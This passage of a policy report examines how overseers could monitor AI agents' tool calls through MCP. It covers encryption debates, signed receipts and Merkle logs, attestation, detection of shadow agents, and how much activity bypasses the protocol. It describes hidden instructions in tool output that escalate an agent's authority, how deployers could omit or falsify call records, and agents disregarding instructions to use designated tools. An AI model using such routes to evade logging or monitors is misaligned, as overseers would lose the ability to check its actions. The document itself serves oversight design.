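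Next they converted the sequences into 42 tests and ran them on official SDKs and reference servers. They report that the tests confirmed violations in working software, but they withheld most of the details while developers were being informed, and they give no failure rate. In one example they describe, the official SDK had no code to clean the output of tools, which may contain hidden instructions to the model. MCP requires servers to clean this output. The gap doesn't prove that servers built with the SDK fail to do so, since a developer could add the missing step, but the careless use of OAuth that Zhou and colleagues found suggests that many would not.

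Zheng and Zhang also modelled combinations of protocols, and 20 of their 21 checks failed. In one case, hidden instructions in a tool's output reach a program that connects MCP to A2A, and the program then gives another agent more authority than that agent should have. Neither protocol's audit arrangements cover what the connecting program did. A gateway that translates between protocols would therefore need its own log.

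The models had only two or three agents, and they describe MCP as it was before July 2026. MCP no longer has sessions, for example, so the principle that credentials should end with the session no longer fits, but the gap in audit trails remains.

Two experiments would show how far an overseer can rely on tool calls. Researchers could send calls with mismatched headers to a large sample of public test servers and count how many servers reject them. They could also give investigators the records that hosts, gateways and tool servers kept of the same tasks, including some with false client names and missing trace numbers. They would then count how many calls the investigators attributed to the right deployer. If the tool servers' records were usually enough to identify the deployer, there would be little reason to add new fields to the protocol. If investigators failed even with all the records,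 a verifiable identity for deployers would be more urgent than another place to block calls.

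## Encryption and records that an outsider can verify

TLS encrypts remote tool calls between the host and the server, so a regulator can't read them from the network. If MCP added an oversight field, only the host and the server would receive it, unless one of them passed it on. Supporters of a neutral protocol want to rely on records kept at the host and the server, which works only if outsiders can trust those records. Opponents of chokepoints have good reason to dislike the usual way around encryption, a gateway that reads everything, but they might accept records that an overseer can check without reading the traffic.

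### What the network can see

Suppose an agent asks a bank's tool server to transfer 500 euros. Before any data moves, the host and the server agree on encryption keys. *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017) describes how. Each side creates a fresh pair of keys, one private and one public, and sends the public key to the other. Each then combines its own private key with the other side's public key. Both sides get the same secret and use it to derive the keys that encrypt the data.

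Someone who records the exchange gets both public keys but can't work out the secret from them. The two sides then discard their private keys, so a thief who breaks into the bank's server next year still can't decrypt this year's recordings. This property is called forward secrecy.

Encryption covers the whole web request, including the headers that name the tool. An internet provider can see the addresses of the two machines, usually the server's name, when they exchanged data, and how much. It can tell that a machine contacted a bank, but not whether the agent checked a balance or transferred money.

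*Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Polk and colleagues, 2024), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends analysing connection metadata when nobody can decrypt the traffic. A burst of connections at three in the morning may justify questioning the deployer, but metadata doesn't let an overseer identify and refuse one forbidden payment among a thousand permitted ones.

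### The price of reading the contents

To learn more, an overseer needs help from one end of the connection or a gateway where the encryption ends.

| Arrangement | How it works | Security cost | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs at the host or server | A program records each call before encryption or after decryption | The log attracts thieves, and its owner can edit it | Fairly low if the program removes passwords and personal data |
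| Reused server key | The server uses one key for many connections and gives the monitor a copy | A thief with the key can decrypt every recorded connection that used it | The monitor can read everything, and the client sees an ordinary connection |
| Exported session keys | The server sends the monitor the keys for each connection | Someone has to deliver and protect a vast number of keys | The monitor can read every connection whose keys it holds |
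| Decrypting gateway | The gateway ends one encrypted connection, inspects the call and opens another | A break-in exposes all the traffic, and a breakdown can stop it | The gateway can read everything, including passwords |

A monitor that works from copied keys can only observe calls, but a gateway can also block them. This makes the gateway more useful for enforcement and more dangerous if misused.

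Souppaya and colleagues would limit decryption to places where it is most useful, such as systems that guard sensitive data and have a small, predictable set of users and destinations. A bank's payment server fits that description, unlike a laptop whose agent visits hundreds of unfamiliar websites. They also want monitors to delete keys as soon as nobody needs the recorded traffic, because a leaked key exposes everything encrypted with it.

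These drawbacks are greater if the monitor belongs to an outsider. A company that decrypts its own traffic already puts its secrets at risk, and a regulator holding keys for a hundred banks would concentrate that risk in one place.

### Why the IETF refused to design for wiretapping

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS and many other internet standards, has argued about monitoring since telephone calls began to move onto the internet. Telephone companies had long built wiretapping features into their equipment, often because the law required it. Engineers designing parts of an internet phone switch in one IETF working group asked whether they should do the same.

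Almost 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss wiretapping features, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Very few argued strongly for the features and many argued against them, though a sizable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands. In May 2000 the IETF announced in RFC 2804 that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards (IETF, 2000).

The IETF, which took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, argued that an international body should not design features around national laws that differ so widely. Because a tap has to work without alerting its target, designers can't guarantee anyone's privacy, even when nobody is using the tap. The extra code also makes the system more complicated and therefore more likely to have flaws. Authorities could use the tap against careless people, but competent criminals can encrypt their own messages.

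This reasoning counts strongly against a hidden tap in MCP. It counts much less against open reporting, because the policy defines wiretapping as delivery to a third party without the knowledge of either the sender or the recipient. A bank that shares its own log of agents' payments with its supervisor is not wiretapping under this definition.

The IETF also wanted people who built taps to publish their designs so that others could look for weaknesses. In *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged*, a message to network operators, Baker (2005) pointed to one such design, which described how Cisco's network equipment could support lawful interception. Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the policy, had published the design with two co-authors in October 2004. The IETF attached a note explaining why such designs belong to individual vendors and not in its standards. Its refusal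 therefore kept wiretapping out of the common protocols, but many networks use equipment that supports it.

Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance led to a firmer statement from the IETF. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), also known as RFC 7258, recorded the IETF's consensus that protocols should make indiscriminate, large-scale monitoring far more expensive or impossible. Its definition of such monitoring covers headers as well as contents. It uses "attack" as a technical term for behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. Motive is irrelevant because a well-meaning agency uses the same techniques as a criminal, and a protocol cannot block one without blocking the other.

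A regulator that secretly collected the headers of every agent's calls would fit this definition. But Farrell and Tschofenig accept that spam filters have to read mail and that network managers have to examine some traffic. They also cite certificate transparency as a form of monitoring that helps defend against surveillance. It relies on public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so that a website's owner can spot a forged one. An overseer of agents could use the same kind of log.

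### The dispute over TLS 1.3

When the IETF redesigned TLS, its position created a problem for banks. Under the previous version, TLS 1.2, a client could encrypt a secret with the server's long-lived public key, a method called RSA key exchange. A company could copy the matching private key to its monitoring devices, which could then decrypt a copy of the traffic without being in its path. TLS 1.3 dropped that method and kept only handshakes with fresh keys, so the devices would stop working.

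On behalf of BITS, Andrew Kennedy wrote to the working group in September 2016 and asked it to delay the standard until there was a workable replacement. BITS was the technology division of a trade association whose members included about 100 of the 150 largest American financial companies. The banks decrypted traffic to find malware, fraud and faults. The law also required them to keep the messages of brokers and some other employees in a form that investigators could read.

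Kennedy objected to each alternative. Decrypting gateways slowed traffic and could break down, and busy servers would struggle to export the right keys. Software on employees' machines was a poor way to supervise them, because the person under suspicion controlled the machine. The same problem arises when a regulator has to rely on a log kept by the deployer it is investigating.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson (2016) answered with a flat no, because "we're trying to build a more secure internet". He also pointed out that the RSA method had been removed about a dozen drafts earlier. The banks kept trying, and that November Fenter and Witty (2016), in *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center*, asked the IETF to work with them on a standard solution.

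In July 2017 Green and colleagues proposed that servers inside a company could reuse one key for many connections, instead of generating a new key for each, and give copies to authorised monitors. Connections from the public would still get a new key each time at the edge of the company's network, and client software would need no changes. They admitted that this deliberately weakened security, since a thief who stole the key could also decrypt connections recorded earlier. But they thought the alternatives were worse for large companies, which would otherwise have to manage billions of exported keys. They also thought ordinary logs were not enough, because programmers can't predict every fault and write a log message for it.

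IETF working groups judge support partly by asking people to hum. Russ Housley (2017), who co-wrote the proposal, reported that the room was evenly split after a debate that month on whether to work on the problem at all.

Critics objected that clients would not know about the monitoring. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) therefore proposed an extension that worked only if both client and server explicitly agreed to give others access. This raised new objections, because anyone watching the network could see which connections had agreed to inspection, and a network or government could treat the rest differently.

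The working group discussed the extension in London in March 2018. According to minutes from the IETF (2018), one participant asked whether the client could know who would receive the key. Another warned that an intruder could use the feature to steal everything crossing a company's network. Stephen Farrell, co-author of the statement on pervasive monitoring, said that researchers had analysed TLS 1.3 extensively but not yet the extension. Supporters replied that the analysis could proceed alongside the work. They wanted to decrypt traffic in real time to watch for fraud and monitor application performance, and after the fact to troubleshoot problems.

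Ermert (2018) reported in *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* that Ted Hardie, who chaired the Internet Architecture Board, warned that governments might require operators to share the keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sided with the banks and argued that well-designed encryption could have a downside for security. The final hum showed no consensus to adopt the proposal. BITS then accused the IETF of providing "privacy for crooks".

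The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) was more receptive to the banks. In October 2018 it published eTLS, or "enterprise TLS", a variant of TLS that reuses a server key. ETSI (2018) presented eTLS as a response to industry's need to detect attacks, fix faults and comply with the law. It had earlier told the IETF that common standards would reduce the need for ETSI's members and others to improvise badly considered workarounds.

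The IETF (2018) objected above all to the name, because people might think the variant was as secure as TLS. It added that reusing a key alone violated the assumptions behind TLS 1.3. ETSI later renamed the variant ETS. The EFF called ETS "snake oil" and feared that public websites would adopt this weaker method, accidentally or deliberately. It argued that a company in control of its servers could log what it needed there and leave out the passwords.

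The banks had real legal duties, and Kennedy was right that whoever controls an endpoint can't be relied on to protect evidence against themselves. But meeting those duties by weakening a protocol that billions of people use would have made many people outside the banks less secure.

### What companies did next

The loss of passive decryption didn't stop companies from adopting TLS 1.3. Dark Reading's *TLS 1.3* described a late 2018 survey of 249 IT and security staff, which found that businesses were adopting it rapidly. NIST began a project with banks and network equipment makers for companies that still needed to read their traffic.

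Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final guide in September 2025. Its authors include Housley and Steven Fenter, who both worked on the 2017 proposal, and staff from JPMorgan Chase and US Bank. The team built three working demonstrations, which used server keys with a limited lifetime, exported session keys and a decrypting gateway. None required changing the TLS 1.3 standard. NIST's *Now Available* concluded that companies could get the visibility they needed while using TLS 1.3.

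The first demonstration resembles the idea the IETF had rejected, so the banks got much of what they wanted, but as something a company does on its own servers rather than as a feature of the protocol. An outside overseer gains little from this, because NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* restricts the techniques to exchanges inside a single enterprise. The reason, according to Souppaya and colleagues, is that users expect TLS 1.3 to protect them, so the company has to tell them about the monitoring by some other means.

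For MCP, this history suggests that a regulator would do better to require records from banks and other deployers than to ask for readable traffic. It would then have to check whether the records are genuine.

### Receipts from both ends

A signed receipt is the simplest form of evidence. It depends on a hash, a short code of fixed length that a program computes from data. If someone changes a transfer from 500 euros to 5,000, the hash changes. If the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly find a different message with the same hash.

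When the agent requests the transfer, the host could sign the hash of the request together with the time and a serial number. The bank's server would sign the hashes of the request it received and of its reply. Each side would keep the other's receipt. If the deployer later produced a log showing a smaller payment, the bank could show the deployer's signature on the hash of the original request.

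The receipts contain no readable details of the payment. But an outsider can easily guess a short, predictable message such as "pay 500 euros" by hashing likely messages and comparing the results with the receipts. Adding a secret random number to each message before hashing it prevents this.

### A log of 1.6 million calls

A deployer could still throw away an inconvenient receipt. An append-only log makes this harder, because people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. Most such logs use a Merkle tree.

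For a log of eight calls, the program hashes each call, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating the pairing leaves two, then one, called the root. The deployer signs the root and sends it to the overseer.

Months later an auditor wants to check that call 3 is in the log. The deployer hands over call 3 and three hashes: the hash of call 4, the combined hash of calls 1 and 2, and the combined hash of calls 5 to 8. The auditor hashes call 3, joins the result to the hash of call 4 and hashes again, then does the same with the other two. If the final result matches the root the overseer already holds, call 3 was in the log and nobody has altered it since, and the auditor has not had to read any other call.

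Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Snap's employees and internal agent made about 1.6 million calls in a week. A log of that size needs a proof of at most 21 hashes, because 1.6 million is between 2²⁰ (1,048,576) and 2²¹ (2,097,152). At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up at most 672 bytes, while a list of every hash in the log would take up 51.2 million bytes.

The overseer has to receive the roots promptly, because a deployer can rewrite the log freely until it sends the next root. Sending a root every minute instead of every week leaves very little time for this. Prompt sending also fixes the weakness in Microsoft's toolkit, where a deployer could rebuild the log unnoticed. Another short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

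A dishonest deployer might keep two logs, each internally consistent, and show one to the regulator and the other to a customer. The regulator and the customer can catch this by comparing the logs' roots, or they can insist that an independent witness sign every root.

### Calls that never reach the log

A Merkle proof shows that a call is in the log and that nobody has changed it, but not that the log contains every call. If a deployer never records a fraudulent transfer, the proofs for its other calls will still be valid.

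Comparing the host's records with the server's narrows this gap.

| Host's record | Server's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present and identical | The call happened as recorded, unless both sides lied |
| Present | Missing | The call never arrived, or the server left it out |
| Missing | Present | The host left it out, or someone else used its credentials |
| Present | Present but different | One side altered its record, or a gateway changed the message on the way |
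| Missing | Missing | There was no call, or both sides left it out |

Serial numbers help as well. If a bank holds receipts 41 and 43 from a host, somebody should be able to produce number 42.

An overseer can check a random sample of calls instead of comparing every one. Suppose a deployer leaves 1% of its calls out of the log, and the overseer gets receipts for 300 randomly chosen calls from the servers that received them. The chance that all 300 appear in the deployer's log is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the overseer has about a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. The proofs for all 300 would take up only about 200 kilobytes.

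This calculation assumes that the deployer doesn't know which servers will hand over receipts. If it does know, it can send its improper calls to the others. The method also fails if the host and server collude, which is easy when the same company runs both, as with local tool servers. Receipts are therefore most valuable where the operators of the host and server have opposing interests. For example, a shop that might later face a refund claim wants evidence of what the customer's agent ordered.

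### Checking the gateway's software

Hardware attestation gives an overseer evidence about the program that keeps the log. Some processors compute a hash of the software as it loads and sign the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The overseer compares this hash with that of a version it has already inspected. If the gateway also creates its TLS key in a protected part of the chip's memory, the overseer can be fairly sure that the encryption ends inside the inspected program, where the deployer can't easily read or change anything.

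Such a gateway could enforce a rule without showing anyone the traffic. For example, it might block payments above 10,000 euros and report only how many it had blocked. This would address some privacy objections to gateways.

The overseer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from processors of this kind. The inspected program may have flaws, and every update needs a new inspection. In terms of Anderson's three conditions, attestation helps to show that a checking mechanism is tamper-proof and is the version someone has verified, but not that every call passes through it. Tool servers could enforce this by refusing calls that don't come through the gateway, but that would make the gateway a compulsory chokepoint.

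### Proposals for agents

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group is developing a general system of signed records. The work began with software, where a company might want to prove that a particular version of a program had passed a security test. The company signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify later.

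The same system could hold statements about tool calls. The agenda of an IETF session about auditing agents lists SCITT as related work, alongside the IETF's attestation work. But SCITT doesn't prescribe what a statement should contain, so agent developers would have to agree on the fields themselves. A receipt also shows only that the service admitted a statement, and doesn't establish that the statement is true.

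In *SMCP*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a Secure Model Context Protocol that would extend MCP with verified identities, permission checks and audit records. In their example, an analyst's agent requests North American sales figures from a tool. The request identifies the analyst and the agent, and includes the task, its risk level and the sensitivity of the data. A separate program compares these with the company's rules and may allow the call with conditions, such as removing personal data. The tool's operator then returns a signed response with a reference number for the audit record.

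An investigator would find such a record far more useful than an ordinary MCP request. But the request in the example has no signature, so the tool's operator would have to rely on the login process to prove that the agent had asked for the figures. The fields listed for the audit log include a signature for each entry but no link to the previous one. The log's owner could therefore delete an entry without invalidating the other signatures, a problem that a Merkle tree would fix.

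The example's log also contains the monthly sales figures, and the tool's settings require the company to keep its records for at least a year. A log this detailed needs almost as much protection as the original data.

SMCP depends on a central registry, and only registered users, agents and tools may take part. Opponents of chokepoints would see this as the kind of gatekeeper they fear. Hou and colleagues illustrate SMCP with examples but don't report testing its speed or its resistance to attacks, and they list reference implementations as future work.

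Records become harder to check when one agent passes a job to another through A2A. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that A2A's signed agent card establishes who an agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that another agent hands to it. cA2A, a proposal for confidential delegation, is meant to limit that authority by using credentials that can only become narrower at each step. It also keeps a record of every handover.

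For instance, a traveller might let an assistant spend up to 200 euros on a hotel. The assistant could then give a booking agent permission to spend 150 euros, but not 300, and the hotel could check the chain of permissions before accepting the reservation. Narrowing permissions is not enough, however. Wei and Xiong note that two agents with permission for one purchase each will make two purchases, so somebody also has to keep a shared count for the whole task. They offer a formal model that includes such counts but have not yet measured it in operation.

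Most of the techniques behind these proposals are well established, but how many omitted calls they would expose when a deployer is hiding some is much less certain. A regulator could find out by running a few ordinary-looking tool servers, keeping receipts for the calls they receive, and comparing these with logs requested from the deployers. In a separate laboratory test, teams controlling both ends of the connection could try to hide a set number of calls from investigators. If deployers' logs contained nearly all the calls to the regulator's servers, a reporting duty with frequent Merkle roots might be enough for most purposes. If many were missing, the case for attested gateways would be stronger, despite the power they would give to whoever approves their software.

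## How much agent activity passes through the protocol

An overseer who relies on MCP can watch or stop only the actions that pass through it. This limit matters most to people who want to build oversight into the protocol, because a compulsory field has no effect on actions that take another route. Low coverage is less of a problem for supporters of a neutral protocol, since a deployer's own rules can apply to every route. Opponents of chokepoints may welcome the gaps because they let people avoid a misused control, but gaps also give authorities a reason to close the other routes.

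Every action had to pass through Anderson's reference monitor. Good figures exist only for coding agents, and nowhere near all of their actions pass through MCP. Nobody has published a measurement for other agents.

### Other routes to the same result

Suppose a developer asks an agent to propose a change to a program stored on GitHub. The agent can call a tool on GitHub's MCP server, but it usually has other ways to do the job.

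| Route | Example | Ordinary reason for using it | Who else may have a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The agent types a command that submits the change | Models already know common commands | GitHub and the owner of the machine |
| Direct call to a service's interface | A short program sends GitHub a web request | There is no extra server to install | GitHub |
| Web browser | The agent fills in a form on a website | Many sites offer agents nothing else | The website, which may not recognise an agent |
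| Tool built into the host | The host's own editor changes a file | It is fast and always available | The host |
| Private protocol | A company's assistant queries its payroll system | It fits systems the company already has | The company |

Cost is another common reason to avoid MCP, though the evidence that MCP costs more is weak. A language model retains nothing between requests, so most hosts send it the description of every available tool each time. GitHub's server has 44 tools, so in a task that takes twenty exchanges, the model processes all 44 descriptions twenty times, and the user pays for the repeated text. The command line needs only a short description, because the model learned the commands in training. Practitioners have estimated that MCP requires between 3 and 35 times as much text as the command line.

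Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tested this by giving the same six-step GitHub task to seven hosts and five models. In thirteen cases, the same host and model finished the task through both MCP and the command line. MCP used from 0.43 to 29 times as much text as the command line, with a median of 0.93, so it did not consistently use more. Two hosts did not support MCP but still completed 19 of 20 runs between them. MCP is evidently unnecessary where a good command-line program exists, although the experiment covered only one task on one service.

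### Agents that ignore their MCP tools

Installing an MCP server does not ensure that an agent will use it. In an earlier trial, Alier Forment and colleagues connected GitHub's server in 21 runs and left the agent's other routes to GitHub open. The agent used only MCP tools in six runs, only shell commands in six, both in six, and no tools in three. In four runs it queried GitHub's web interface directly. Telling the agent in the prompt which route to use made little difference.

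*CodeCompass* (2026) reports a similar result for an MCP tool that shows how the parts of a program depend on one another. The agent had instructions to call this tool before editing any file, but it made no MCP call in 51 of 88 trials (58%). The tool seems to have helped, since trials with at least one call had an average score of 99.5%, compared with 80.2% for the rest. A better-designed prompt increased use on only some tasks.

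These agents had no reason to conceal their activity, but they used whichever route the model happened to select. An overseer should therefore expect gaps even in the records of honest deployers.

### What share of calls uses MCP

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available figure. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had installed a program that records what their coding agents do. Of 1,996,558 tool calls, 27,327 (1.4%) went to MCP servers, while more than 45% were shell commands. Even the small group of shell commands that contact other machines, such as `curl` and `ssh`, outnumbered the MCP calls.

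The developers volunteered and worked on open-source projects, so they may not resemble programmers at a bank. About 69% of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code, and about 16% came from the repository of the company that makes the recording program.

The figure also counts every call equally. An agent may read a hundred files on the developer's machine before it does anything that affects anyone else, and few overseers would care about the reading. But some of the activity outside MCP could affect other people. The agents ran `git` and `gh`, programs that can change code on GitHub, more than seven times as often as they made MCP calls.

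Larger collections of tool calls do not count MCP calls separately. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered 28.5 million tool calls by agents that run on GitHub's own computers. File operations accounted for 39.9%, shell commands 37.4% and operations on GitHub, such as posting comments, 3.8%. *TraceLab* (2026) studied coding agents and found that the three most popular tools accounted for over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of those by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

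Agents use different tools for different tasks. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that shell, reading and editing tools dominated coding tasks, while web tools mattered much more on GAIA, a set of test questions for general assistants. But the agents also fetched web pages from the shell with `curl`, which made up about a quarter of some models' shell commands on GAIA.

No published study gives MCP's share for agents in general, or for agents that shop, make payments or do office work in ordinary use. The 1.4% figure covers one group of programmers and should not be used as an estimate of agent activity elsewhere.

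Even if a high share of agent activity passed through the protocol, an overseer might not see clearly what the agents were doing. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested the safety of agents in shared professional workspaces, where they had MCP servers for email, calendars, documents and running code. In 180 runs with the model Gemini 3.8, the agent made 8,700 direct MCP calls, of which 87.6% ran code and only 66 went to the mail server. The agent's code searched files and inspected spreadsheets, and a single call could combine several such operations. As with `execute_sql`, an overseer monitoring a gateway could infer little from the tool's name alone.

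### A survey of 177,000 tools

Some overseers may be content to know which tools agents have, without seeing any calls. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn this way. Stein works at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The survey drew 73,338 candidates from GitHub, the MCP server catalogue Smithery and two lists of well-known servers. Stein removed duplicates, servers with no GitHub stars, and entries that were not working MCP servers with clearly described tools. The remaining 19,388 servers offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

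A language model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also judged whether each server gave access to something narrow, such as one company's service, or something general, such as a web browser. Finally, it matched each tool to a type of work in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. People with degrees in machine learning independently classified samples and agreed with the model 81% of the time on perception, reasoning or action, about 78% on the type of work and 72% on breadth of access. These rates are high enough to identify broad trends but not to rely on the classification of any one tool.

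Stein estimated the servers' popularity from monthly downloads on npm and PyPI, the standard sources of JavaScript and Python packages. The download data covered 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in sixteen months, although they made up only 36% of published tools. Much of the increase came from software that lets an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Servers that give this kind of general access grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

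A regulator can gather this information cheaply and without anyone's permission, and some of it is available early. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. The survey was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wanted early signs of payments by agents. The Bank could treat a sudden rise in payment tools as a signal to start questioning firms.

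Stein presents the method as a first scan, to be followed by interviews, company surveys and data from AI providers. It shows what agents could do, not what any particular agent did, so it cannot replace watching calls or checking records. It may also become less informative. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but an agent can use a browser tool to read the news or to move money. Tools that agents write for themselves as needed would not appear in a public catalogue.

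### Why downloads are not calls

Stein uses downloads as a stand-in for usage, but the two can differ widely. A developer may download a server once and call it ten thousand times, or never. An automated system that sets up a new machine for every job may download the same server each time.

The method also treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine editing tools and one search tool, one download counts as nine uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, even if the agent only searches. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers increasingly install servers that let agents act, but not that 65% of agents' calls are actions.

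The download counts leave out remote servers, which users do not need to download. They also leave out connectors built into chatbots, copies that companies keep on their own systems, and private tools, including those behind company gateways. Developers are probably overrepresented too. IT tools accounted for 90% of downloads but about 80% of the uses recorded by Smithery, whose figures include some remote servers.

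Thirteen servers accounted for 79.3% of server downloads from npm. This concentration provides only a limited chokepoint, because npm mainly distributes servers that people run on their own machines. The publisher of a popular package can change the software for many users at once, but does not automatically receive their calls or get a chance to refuse them.

### Agents that companies have not approved

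Public catalogues can't show which agents are running inside a company, and often the company doesn't know either. Employees install agents without asking, or write their own in a few dozen lines of code. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a program for finding such agents on Windows computers.

They divide agents and related software into nine classes. Six consist mostly of recognisable products: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, AI code editors, assistants added to other editors, programs that run models locally, and browsers with agents. The other three are programming frameworks, home-made agents and supporting software such as MCP servers.

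Evidence of an agent can come from six places: the program's identity, its behaviour while running, its network connections, installation records, settings and history. On the test machine, Claude Code left traces in all six. A home-made script that imitated Claude Code left only two traces: a connection to an AI service and a shell it had started.

Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone cannot identify such a script, because an ordinary program that downloads packages and runs commands may behave the same way. They call such a program a behavioural twin. Their Agent Detector therefore combines behaviour with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. For example, one rule flags a program that is connected to a known AI service and has started a shell. The detector is designed to scan every hour without reading prompts or documents. It shows the user a notice about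 the company's policy but does not block anything.

The test used twelve synthetic agents, three other pieces of AI software and nine ordinary workloads, three of them behavioural twins. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one laptop and compared their detector with three simpler methods. The table gives the outcome that occurred in most of the five runs, with a standard user's permissions.

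| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Ordinary workloads wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of common programming runtimes | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

With administrator permissions, Agent Detector found eleven of the twelve agents and again raised no false alarms.

These results overstate the detector's accuracy, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It found two of the twelve agents in only three of the five standard runs. Several test cases had exposed faults in earlier versions of the detector, which the pair then fixed. The scans also ran seconds after each agent started, when the evidence was fresh. When scans ran at random times in a separate experiment, 15 of 40 detected an agent that connected only occasionally. Nine workloads are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if they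 were a random sample of ordinary software, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of about one in three.

The catalogue needs constant updating to cover new AI services and products. The scan reads the MCP settings in a user's own profile but not those that developers store with a single project. Hourly scans miss programs that start and finish between them, and a scan of a laptop can't find agents that run entirely in the cloud.

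Only one of the twelve synthetic agents used an MCP server. That proportion was a design choice, not an estimate of how common such agents are, but it illustrates how many forms an agent can take without MCP. Canale and Soulis also cite a security vendor's count of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor's customers and the *SWE-chat* volunteers are different groups, but the figures from both suggest that many programmers have MCP installed and use it for a small part of their work.

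An employer can run such a detector because it manages the laptops. A regulator normally has no comparable access, and few people would want it to have any. Even with the detector's findings, a regulator would learn which agents exist but not what they have done.

### A scarce resource behind the protocol

Low coverage may not matter if MCP is the only way for agents to reach what needs protecting. An agent with a shell can run any command, but it can't move money from a bank account without a credential that the bank accepts. If agents can access the account only through the bank's tool server, every transfer they make has to pass through it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls and 14 use MCP, the same share as in *SWE-chat*. If all its payments are among those 14, someone overseeing payments through MCP can see every one.

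The experiment with GitHub offers some direct support. Withholding a credential worked better than telling agents what to do. In their main trial, Alier Forment and colleagues gave the MCP server its own credential for the private repository and left the agent's shell without one, so an agent that tried to use GitHub's command-line program would fail. Of the 17 MCP runs with a record of tool use, 11 used only MCP tools, three mixed in shell commands, one used a built-in note-taking tool, and two never called MCP. Agents still used the shell, but it no longer gave them access to the repository.

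Here the experimenters controlled the machine and wanted the restriction to hold. A deployer who owns an account can usually give an agent the password or let it use a browser that is already logged in. The approach therefore works best for an outside overseer when an independent organisation, such as a bank, controls the account and applies the same limits on every route to it.

The resource must also be hard to replace. A particular company's private code has no substitute, but someone who wants to pay a stranger may be able to use cryptocurrency instead of a bank. Many harmful acts need no scarce resource. An agent can write a thousand threatening messages with a model that runs on its owner's computer and send them from free email accounts, which are easy to get.

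A tool server can control which data an agent receives, but not what the agent does with it. A hospital's server, for example, can log an agent's request for a patient's records and limit how many it hands over. Once the agent has the records, it can copy them elsewhere with a shell command that doesn't go through MCP. The case for oversight through the protocol is therefore stronger for payments, where the harmful act takes place at the bank, than for confidential information, where it may take place afterwards.

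Even for payments, coverage comes from the bank's control of the account, not from MCP. This favours the neutral position. Forcing all agents to use MCP would close more gaps, but it would also let every service decide which agents to admit, the power Amazon sought over Comet.

To find out where MCP's coverage is good enough, researchers would have to count the actions that change something for other people, such as payments, messages, published code and deleted records, instead of counting all calls. They could ask deployers in several industries to record everything their agents did for a month, on the machine as well as in the host, and then work out what share of each kind of action went through MCP. If the protocol carried nearly all the payments but few of the messages, a financial regulator could rely on it, but a consumer regulator would have to look elsewhere. If it carried few of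 either, adding oversight fields to MCP would achieve little until banks and other services had brought the remaining routes under the same rules.

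## What can be judged from tool calls alone

Even if an overseer receives every tool call an agent makes, complete and unaltered, building oversight into MCP is worthwhile only if those calls are enough to tell good conduct from bad. If the overseer also needs the user's instructions and whatever the agent has read, the host can judge better, as supporters of a neutral protocol expect. Opponents of chokepoints have reason to care about false alarms, which can block or expose someone who did nothing wrong.

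### Rules that a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch the steps of a single run of a program and halt the run if the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite step and nothing later can undo it.

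The rule "never pay more than $500 in total" is a safety property. Suppose an agent pays $200, then $250, then tries to pay $100. A monitor that keeps a running total can refuse the third payment because it would bring the total to $550. The monitor doesn't need information about the agent's reasons for paying or its next actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the same reasoning to agents' tool calls and shows that a monitor with simple counters can also enforce a daily cap for each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

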